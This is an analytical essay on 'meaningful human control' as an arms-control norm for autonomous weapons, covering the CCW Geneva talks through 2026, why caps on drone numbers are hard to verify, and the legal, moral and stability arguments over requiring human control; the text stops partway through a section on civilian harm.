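# Meaningful Human Control as an Arms-Control Norm for Autonomous Weapons

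## Autonomous weapons, arms control and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Arms control is the effort by states to restrain weapons or their use through agreements and policies. Much of it has dealt with things inspectors can see and count, such as missiles, warships and stocks of poison gas. Autonomous weapons are hard to regulate this way because their autonomy comes mostly from software. Many states and campaign groups have therefore proposed meaningful human control as a standard for the people who use such weapons. It would require that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon's use to decide on its effects and be accountable for them.

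### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft, not an autonomous weapon, though newspapers often print its picture beside the term. Its crew sits on the ground, possibly on another continent, watches through the aircraft's cameras and releases its missiles. The crew's distance does not make the aircraft autonomous, because a person still picks each target and fires. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the British government's 2012 statement to parliament that all use of the Reaper's weapons depends on commands from the flight crew.

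A soldier with a Javelin, a shoulder-fired homing missile for destroying tanks, chooses a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself, so the soldier can run for cover. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes "fire and forget" missiles like this as semi-autonomous, because their users intend them to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

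A commander who fires the SMArt 155, an artillery shell, decides which patch of ground it will search. Its sensors then look there for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. After launch, the commander cannot choose which object it strikes. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) points out that a tractor, lorry or school bus also has a warm engine, so the shell might strike one of those instead.

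The distinction between the missile and the shell is less firm than these examples suggest. Under the American directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad to be such a group. The same shell, such as the SMArt 155, can therefore be classified differently depending on what the commander knew. If she fires at a column that her scouts have located, she has arguably chosen the targets, but if she fires at a road junction where tanks might pass, the sensors select them.

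States discussing these weapons at the UN in Geneva adopted their own description on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that it covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the operator, resulting in loss of life. In a UN transcript from that day, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore falls within the description even if that mode is intended only for emergencies. The restriction to lethal systems comes from the terms of the Geneva talks. Article 36 had argued in 2013 that the concern should extend to injury and to damage to property and the environment.

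A weapon system can be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. It may have to move, gather intelligence, find targets, exchange data with other systems and monitor its own condition, and engineers can automate any of these while leaving the rest to people. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) lists all five as functions that autonomy already supported. A drone could take off, navigate and land by itself but still need a human order for every shot. The Phalanx, a gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, cannot move without its ship, but its crew can set it to find, track and fire at a missile unaided. The arms-control argument is about the targeting tasks, so it does not cover a self-flying drone whose crew handles them.

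The technology for autonomous targeting dates back to the 1970s, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 2017 the institute's researchers found that its performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, so that weakness is not a reliable safeguard. For decades the weapons that used the technology were mostly defensive and often fixed in place with their operators nearby, according to *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Much of the campaign's worry is that those limits of place and purpose are falling away.

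### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds the people who use autonomous weapons as it binds everyone else who fights. It puts three main duties on an attacker:

- Distinction: direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage you anticipate.
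- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three depend on facts about one place at one moment. A lorry carrying ammunition in the morning is a military objective, but by the afternoon it may be carrying a family, with its engine giving off the same heat. Proportionality also requires judgment. Article 36 observes that nobody can say in general how much civilian harm is too much for a given military advantage, and that lawyers and governments disagree about what to weigh and how to treat uncertainty. So far the law has left that judgment to a person, but states dispute whether it must remain so.

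### Where the phrase came from

"Meaningful human control" grew out of a British argument. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was much less definite. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without referring to any human authority, as "only a small technical step". It added that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could properly assess the principles of IHL.

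Article 36 compared the two statements in its April 2013 paper and argued that a promise of human control means little until the government explains what the control consists of. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so on a loose enough reading every weapon is under human control. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude that reading. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and outlined the requirements as adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

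The idea spread quickly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in the same year that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", in a speech covered by IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November, Article 36 sent diplomats in Geneva a memo with an example that has lasted. A person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and who has no other information, is in the loop but has no worthwhile control.

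As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people began to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the end. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that this led some readers to think the phrase meant control over the weapon system, and others to think it meant control over certain functions of the weapon. The difference matters in practice because a defence ministry could claim control over a weapon system by testing it thoroughly and approving it once, while control over individual attacks needs somebody to think about each attack.

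### The Geneva forum

The November memo went to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty concluded in 1980 to restrict weapons that injure excessively or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. States add protocols to the treaty to cover particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the 2013 meeting, the parties agreed to begin talks on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally three times from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 the parties decided to create a standing Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group is open to every party, and to other states, international organisations and campaign groups.

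The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a text. The expert group's 2020 round dragged on until April 2021 and produced no agreed substantive report, only a summary in the chair's own name. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Clauses that looked settled could therefore be reopened on the last day, and some were. After the group adopted its report in September 2026, Austria's delegate welcomed the result but complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. The statement appears in the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

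Critics of consensus tend to overlook that it led Russia and China to accept the September text along with Austria, which no treaty drafted among like-minded states could claim. However, that text was a set of elements, and the November review conference set no mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, two of the convention's 128 parties by Ziegler's count.

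### Three questions about any arms-control measure

People debating what should happen next often treat three separate questions as one: what a measure restricts, what legal form it takes, and how to verify compliance.

An arms-control measure can restrict the number of weapons, the type of weapon or how weapons are used. A quantitative limit caps how many weapons of a defined kind a state may hold. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. A category ban forbids a type of weapon altogether, as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does for anti-personnel mines. A rule of conduct restricts how armed forces may use a weapon, but not whether they may own it or how many they may hold. For example, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits dropping them from aircraft on a military target located among a concentration of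 civilians.

Meaningful human control is essentially a rule of conduct, and most of the serious proposals combine it with a ban. Article 36 wanted both a duty of control over every attack and a ban on weapons that could not satisfy it. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. In an August 2026 working paper, it recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing armies to use the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a bridge that troops happen to be crossing (ICRC, 2026).

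The legal force of a norm depends on the form it takes. A treaty binds the states that join it, while a declaration, such as the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW parties endorsed in 2019, carries political weight but no legal obligation. A national policy binds only a government's own officials. The American directive of 2023 is quite demanding in places. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But a later administration can rewrite the directive without other states' consent.

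Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. New START provided for on-site inspections and regular data exchanges. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans a whole category of weapons, has never had an inspection system.

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour, which may or may not be part of a binding treaty, so the familiar choice between "a norm or a treaty" for autonomous weapons seems badly framed. States can write a norm into a treaty, as they did with the norm against poison gas in 1925 and 1993, or leave it to military doctrine and habit. Even a binding treaty may provide no way to detect violations.

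The expert group in Geneva had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates spent three years on the wording without deciding what kind of document they were drafting. On the day the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that the country was ready to accept the text but that the work must not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. A week later, Russia took the position that human control is important for compliance with IHL, that each state should decide on its forms and methods, and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. Even a government that resists making the norm law therefore supports it on paper, but the value of that support depends on what each government would accept as control.

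To serve as arms control for weapons that are hard to count, a rule about human control must pass four tests. States must be able to write it precisely enough that two of them, reading it in good faith, would approve and condemn the same attacks. Commanders and operators must be able to follow it at the speed of combat. Someone outside the unit must be able to check that they did. Finally, a government must be willing to keep to it in a war that it is losing, against an enemy that does not follow it.

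## Why limits on numbers fit autonomous weapons badly

In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit the total tonnage of battleships each could own. They sent no inspectors, but each government could keep a fair count of its rivals' fleets from a distance. A battleship had heavy armour and large guns that no merchant ship carried, and it took years to build in a shipyard that foreign spies could watch.

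Battleships met four conditions that any cap on numbers needs:

- A defined unit: both sides must agree on what counts as one weapon, or in this case one ton.
- A visible difference: an observer must be able to tell the limited item from similar items that the treaty permits.
- A slow-moving stock: a count must stay roughly true until the next one.
- Tolerable inspections: if checking requires a visit, the visitors must not learn too much about everything else on the site.

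A limit on numbers needs a defined unit to count, and autonomous weapons are hard to define. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) explains that governments usually class weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose. Autonomy can appear in any of these classes, because engineers can add it to virtually any weapon. The researchers conclude that states cannot meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons as a class, and that it is hard to say when added functions turn a "human controlled" system into an "autonomous" one. Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, used a similar argument against a ban in 2016: "It is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, quoted the line in evidence to a UK Parliament committee.

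Fallon's objection is weaker now that states in Geneva have adopted a description, but a description that works for a rule of conduct may be useless for counting. The usual definition covers the CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sits on the seabed and releases a torpedo when its sensors detect a submarine. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI: Seek and Destroy*, point out that this definition puts the mine in the same category as a modern AI targeting system. If a treaty counted the mine and a palm-sized quadcopter as one weapon each, the total would be a very poor measure of military power.

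### Telling weapons apart without giving secrets away

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why states manage to limit some weapons but not others. It scores 24 weapon technologies, some of them split into periods, on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how similar the two versions look, whether manufacturers develop them differently, whether armies deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread further, so they are usually more integrated.

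When military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, cheating is hard to detect, so a state needs more information about what its rival is doing. Sharing that information is dangerous if the technology is also used throughout the rival's military and civilian economy. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to look for hidden military production may also learn how the company builds its power systems and which buildings to bomb in a war. Nuclear technology has far fewer uses, so inspecting it reveals less about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspections for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider security concern, since a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

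Only close inspection would catch cheating when a technology is hard to distinguish, but neither side will allow such inspection when the technology is also widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
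| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: proposals but no agreement |

The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme was using the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Drones became harder to tell apart. Military drones were easy to pick out until 2006, but a commercial market in small, cheap drones then produced many that look just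 like them.

Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons are the closest parallel to efforts to limit autonomous weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. At one point the Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would never use it against satellites, but struggled to find a way to prove it.

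The theory has some weaknesses. Only five cases fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, where the lack of any agreement counts as strong support for the theory, although it is hard to see who would have wanted one. Another is biological weapons, which did get a treaty, though one without inspections. AI is not among the 24 technologies, so the prediction that efforts to control it will meet "insurmountable challenges" is an extrapolation.

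The underlying mechanism is still persuasive, and the difficulty is probably greater here than it implies. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an outsider can tell a military drone from a civilian one. A cap on autonomous weapons also requires the outsider to tell an autonomous military drone from a piloted one, and the two may differ only in their software.

### Counting one drone four ways

Suppose an army owns 100,000 quadcopters of one model. A soldier steers each one into its target by video. Of these drones, 60,000 carry a small computer that steadies the flight and holds the course when the enemy jams the radio link. The army keeps 120,000 warheads in separate depots. Overnight, it sends the 60,000 drones with computers an update that lets them search for vehicles, choose one and attack it without a pilot.

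Some weapons can already operate either under manual control or autonomously. Carrer and colleagues report that, according to the Turkish company STM, a soldier can fly its Kargu attack drone by hand or let it find and strike targets on its own.

| What the treaty counts | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Warheads | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Onboard processors | 60,000 | 60,000 |
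| Installed copies of the targeting software | 0 | 60,000 |

The airframe count includes 40,000 drones that cannot run the update. It may also include every quadcopter of the same model that a farmer or photographer owns. Russell (2022) warns that open-source AI and a light onboard processor are enough to turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, so leaving out civilian drones would give the army a large reserve. The airframe count also omits other vehicles that can carry the software. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell's article in Issues in Science and Technology, lists possible platforms from quadcopters three centimetres across to self-driving tanks. An army that reached its limit on quadcopters could move to another vehicle.

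Counting warheads at least excludes photographers' drones. But the same warhead can be used whether a person or software chooses the target, so the figure of 120,000 includes ammunition for piloted drones as well as spares. The count omits drones that destroy targets by ramming them and unarmed drones that select targets for a gun some miles away. It also gives little warning, since soldiers can attach a warhead shortly before launch.

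The processor count happens to be right on Tuesday, but on Monday it is 60,000 too high because the same computers are only steadying the flight. Many civilian drones also carry similar computers to avoid trees. The count would miss a drone that sends its pictures to a computer elsewhere and receives the target back; Conn and colleagues note that recognition software can run on board or off. It would also miss older weapons like the CAPTOR, which chose its targets with 1970s electronics.

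Only the software count is right on both days, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Inspectors would have to examine the code on each drone, and their findings would hold only until the next update. A copy of the software costs almost nothing to make and does not show up on a satellite photograph. The army could delete the program before a visit and restore it that evening. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to resist showing their algorithms at all, for fear of revealing how other weapons work.

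Negotiators could try to avoid this problem by counting every drone that can accept the update. But the words "capable of" in the Geneva description do not obviously settle whether a drone that needs only an update is already capable. If such drones count, an army with only piloted drones could exceed the cap without ever having built an autonomous weapon. If they don't, the army can stay under the cap until just before a war and then install the update. Counting only drones that have a suitable airframe, processor and warhead would wrongly include fewer drones, but the same dilemma would remain.

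Russell has a similar worry about whole armed forces. The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* reports his concern that once a military has fully connected its systems, handing them to a general-purpose AI would take only a software upgrade.

### Stocks that turn over in weeks

Even if states agreed on a unit, current production would make the count hard to keep. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Many of these are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated Ukraine's FPV output for 2026 at 8 to 9 million, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили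 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The plan announced at the end of 2023 was for about one million drones.

Russia's output is on a similar scale. Denis Manturov, its first deputy prime minister, said in 2026 that Russian factories could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023. That is nearly 5.5 million a year, according to vg-news.ru's *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*. Ukrainian intelligence believes the figure will be higher, and that Russia intends to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with 7.8 million warheads for various types of drone, РБК-Україна reported. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, has said that Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027, according to Билык's *20 миллионов дронов* (2026).

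Long-range drones are far fewer. Ukraine builds about 300 a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. A country's drone count can therefore be in the thousands or the millions, depending on the type counted.

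All these figures come from people with a reason to impress or alarm, and none separates autonomous drones from piloted ones, but they still show why a numerical limit would be hard to apply. Manturov's figure for Russian capacity and the Ukrainian estimate of Russia's plan for the same year differ by almost two million drones, more than a thousand times New START's limit on deployed warheads. At Manturov's rate, Russian factories could reach a cap of 100,000 drones in a week. Attack drones are also destroyed when they hit, so the number an army holds depends partly on how heavily it fought that month.

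The totals are also growing too fast for a treaty to set a sensible baseline. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures cover the agency's purchases, not national production as the headline suggests. In Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), a Russian deputy defence minister claimed that deliveries to his army had more than doubled compared with 2025. Both armies would have been close to even a generous ceiling agreed in 2025 before their parliaments could ratify the treaty.

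Inspections would be no easier to arrange. Outsiders know about one planned carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan only because somebody leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), the plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78% by 2029. A cap with proper declarations would require Russia to disclose such information itself, which would give its enemy a list of targets.

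Limits on numbers would work somewhat better in peacetime, when armies would stop using up their drones, factories would slow down, and an annual count might be useful. But the factories would remain, and a limit is most valuable in the weeks before a war, when a government has the strongest reason to increase production again.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. Other governments would then watch what a weapon does, which requires less access to factories and code. They admit the drawback that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. States that adopt a rule about human control would be betting that this drawback is worth accepting.

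### Where numbers and sizes could still help

Limits on numbers fit large uncrewed warships and aircraft better, because these are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. In those respects they are closer to the battleships limited by treaty in 1922 than to quadcopters. Vaynman and Volpe list ships and aircraft among the technologies that states have managed to limit, checking compliance through intelligence or, as in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, restricted inspections.

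To avoid the software question, a cap would have to cover every uncrewed warship above a certain displacement and every uncrewed military aircraft above a certain weight, whether a person or software chooses the targets. Such a cap looks feasible, but it would limit uncrewed weapons rather than autonomous ones. It would include the Reaper, whose crew picks each target, and leave out a crewed ship whose Phalanx gun fires by itself. A navy could exempt a vessel by putting a few sailors aboard. The cap would also miss small drones, including the hundreds that one large ship might launch. The naval precedent may make the idea look a little more feasible than it is, because an uncrewed ship that carries missiles in containers needs neither armour nor big guns, so it could pass for a cargo vessel more easily than a battleship could.

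Russell and others have proposed a treaty that would forbid autonomous weapons below a minimum size or payload and permit those above it. This is a category ban with a boundary that an inspector can check with a scale, but its purpose is to hold down numbers. Russell expects future attacks to come from swarms of thousands or more cheap robots, each carrying just enough to kill one person, according to Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*. If every weapon had to be much larger, an attacker would need more money, lorries and launch sites to kill the same number of people one by one. Russell also argues, in a passage quoted in Weekly Worker's *Rise of the killer machines*, that range, speed and payload will constrain these weapons more than any weakness in their AI. A minimum size would therefore act on the properties that matter most for mass attack.

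A size rule would not stop everyone. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell accepted that armed groups would find it easier over time to make small quantities of these weapons. He compared the aim to that of the chemical weapons treaty, which keeps large quantities off the market even though small amounts are not hard to make. That seems a reasonable standard, and a size rule could meet it by stopping factories from mass-producing purpose-built swarms and companies from exporting them.

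A minimum weight for autonomous weapons would be much weaker against armies that already own millions of small piloted drones. Those drones would remain legal, and an overnight update could make them autonomous, and therefore illegal, without changing their weight. Extending the minimum to piloted drones would close that gap, but neither Ukraine nor Russia is likely to give up the weapon it now builds in the greatest numbers. The minimum would also not restrict heavier autonomous weapons, including those that can kill many people at once.

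A minimum payload would also encourage heavier warheads. An army that wanted to attack one vehicle autonomously would have to use a bigger explosion than the job required, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep civilian harm low. A minimum size would forbid autonomous versions of the small interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. Powers notes that these interceptors cost less than $2,000 each, according to the charity that funds some of them. A treaty could exempt drones that attack only other drones, but that exemption would again depend on software, which determines what a drone attacks.

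## The case for and against human control as the rule

A rule about how people use weapons avoids the problem of counting the weapons, but states still need a reason to adopt it. Supporters of human control make legal and moral arguments for it, and they also expect it to make wars less likely to escalate. Russia, the United States and several other military powers answer that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons may spare civilians and that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague. The war in Ukraine has added the practical objection that jamming can cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator.

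### Judgement, blame and the decision to kill

The legal argument for human control is that IHL imposes its duties on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement", which people cannot delegate to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose what it strikes, so she has to judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in its search area and for as long as it is active.

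Suppose a commander sends a drone over a district for six hours to look for buses, because the enemy moves troops in them. A bus that carries soldiers at noon may be taking children home at three. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar bus to illustrate this risk. The commander can assess a strike at noon but not one at three. If she limits the search to ten minutes, on a stretch of road her scouts are watching, she can assess that strike in advance too.

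This example also shows the limits of the legal argument. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, describes an online meeting in May 2025 at which Australia supported the draft wording on control but agreed with the United States that the law does not separately require control, which is only a means of complying. Britain conceded this but said nobody could comply without control. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. Human Rights Watch replied that control has to come at the time of the attack, because the person must weigh civilian harm in a situation that changes quickly. That seems right for an attack on a city street but wrong for defending a warship on the open sea against a missile, where there is little civilian harm to weigh. The legal argument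 therefore supports tight limits on time, area and targets, but it supports requiring a person to approve each strike only in some cases.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes a related argument, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the Russian Federation instead places responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use. A state can write that into its military law, but criminal courts usually ask what a defendant knew or intended, and an officer who could not have foreseen an attack on a school bus has a decent defence. If the court convicts him anyway, he is a scapegoat, and if it acquits him, nobody answers for the deaths. The Russian submission partly addresses this problem by requiring that the official understand the weapon and that the control system allow an operator or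 a higher-level system to intervene and shut the weapon down. If the operator also had enough time to decide, this would come close to what campaigners mean by meaningful human control.

The moral argument, which does not depend on courts, is that killing someone is a decision a person should have to make and live with. On this view, a sensor that matches a heat signature has not made a decision in that sense. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", in a statement carried by WZDM. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* quotes Heyns, the UN rapporteur who took up the idea of human control in 2013, warning of effects on "the protection and the value of life".

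Russia objected to the moral argument on legal grounds in 2025, writing that humanity and public conscience cannot be the sole basis for restricting a weapon. This objection is weak, since states may agree on a rule for any reason. A more serious difficulty is that software might one day kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do. If it did, more bystanders would die because states insisted on a human decision as a matter of principle, and those people would have had no say in it. The moral argument also has little force when a weapon attacks only incoming missiles. It is a much better argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people than for a duty of control over every autonomous weapon.

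### Fast exchanges and changing technology

The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of losing human control. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats that are set to return fire at once. One boat mistakes a flare for a missile launch and shoots. The other navy's boats answer within a second, and more boats join in. By the time an admiral hears about it, a dozen boats are sinking and both governments are under pressure to retaliate. If a sailor had been required to approve each shot, he or she might have recognised the flare and prevented the exchange.

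However, a sailor with three seconds to decide may not add a useful pause. The Interagency Institute told the May 2025 meeting that human control can be meaningful only while operations move no faster than people can think. Some defences, such as guns that shoot down missiles, are valuable because they work faster than that.

The stability argument also requires more human control than the legal one. A commander may be able to satisfy IHL by limiting a weapon's area and time of operation beforehand, but such limits would not have stopped the boats, which were where their navies had put them. To interrupt the exchange, a person must be able to intervene between shots. The governments that say direct control is not always necessary have not accepted a general rule requiring this.

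Supporters also point out that a rule on human control names no hardware, so it should not become obsolete as technology changes. The chair of the Geneva talks, In den Bosch, told states in September 2026 that their description of autonomous weapons was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to a United Nations transcript. This is a good reason to prefer the rule to a list of banned drones or a cap on their number, but not to existing IHL, which names no hardware either.

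Even if a rule doesn't name specific technologies, its wording affects which weapons it covers. At the May 2025 meeting, several governments wanted the definition to require that a weapon "identify" its target as well as select and engage it. Austria objected that only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions, which are attack drones that circle while they look for a target, would then count as autonomous. The description adopted in 2026 does include identification. A rule can therefore remain in force for decades while the number of weapons it covers depends on how governments interpret "identify".

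### Whether existing law is enough

Moscow's objection has not changed since 2021, when the Russian Federation told the expert group that it considered existing regulation sufficient. The American position is more detailed. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) finds the same three arguments in Washington's statements:

- IHL already demands human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions.
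- A fixed standard of control would handicap forces that face an enemy without one.
- Commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon are already accountable for it.

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that Washington's position had hardened over the previous six months (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and had support from Russia, India and Turkey.

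Part of this is sensible, because a rule written for bombing in cities could stop a ship from defending itself. The Lieber Institute notes that, on the American view, a defence against incoming drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. But supporters of the rule mostly agree, which is why the draft called for "context-appropriate" control.

The main weakness of the American position is that armies now observe limits that the law does not clearly require, so they may be able to drop them without breaking any rule. The ICRC reports that an operator can almost always intervene, but that armies are beginning to relax their limits.

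States have also added to the law before when a new weapon worried them. In 1868 they renounced certain exploding bullets, and in the 1990s they banned blinding lasers before those weapons had spread. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, Pakistan similarly argued at the March 2026 session in Geneva that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, rather than whether its wording already appears in international humanitarian law.

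The September negotiations are another reason to doubt that a new rule would merely repeat the old ones. At the start of the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia instead forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

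A government that thought the law already required this review would lose little by writing it down. The United States could reply that the law requires such review only in some situations. That would be consistent, but it would mean that a machine may lawfully select some targets that no person reviews, which many supporters of the rule want to prevent. The two sides therefore disagree about which attacks need human review, not only about whether the law needs restating. Russia went further in November, objecting even to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

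### Whether the phrase is too vague

Russia argued in 2024 that "meaningful human control" had no general relation to law and only politicised the talks. The United States said in 2025 that governments read the phrase and its variants differently, and that combining them into one standard would leave even more room for interpretation. South Korea, which agreed that new rules were needed, shared this worry and asked for at least a footnote or a page of explanation. Article 36, the campaign group that coined the phrase, answered that it was shorthand for more specific duties, but the American delegate thought even the shorthand would confuse people.

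The US alternatives are hardly more precise. Two officers could disagree about "good faith human judgement and care" as easily as about meaningful control. International humanitarian law has also functioned for decades with a ban on "excessive" civilian harm, though no treaty sets a numerical threshold for it.

When governments describe control in detail, their descriptions are often similar. Russia said in a 2024 paper that a state can exercise control by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and by keeping the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. The ICRC wants a treaty requiring nearly the same measures, and also requiring that most autonomous weapons be kept away from civilians. The main difference is that Russia would let each state choose its own measures.

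This discretion matters more for arms control than the vagueness does. If each government decides for itself what control requires, a rival can never show that it has broken the rule. It is therefore better to respond to the vagueness by writing down the details than by abandoning the idea. The September text has not settled the matter. The American delegate praised it for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment", but Turkey stated for the record that these terms create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript.

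### Civilian harm and jammed radio links

Opponents of new restrictions also say that autonomy could make war less deadly for civilians. In its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States argues that missing such benefits can matter as much as running risks. Russia, in its 2024 paper, expects autonomous weapons to make fewer errors than human operators. It attributes some human errors to the operator's mental or physical state, and others to "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Supporters of human control would see those attitudes as a reason to keep the operator, because a soldier with a conscience may refuse to fire.

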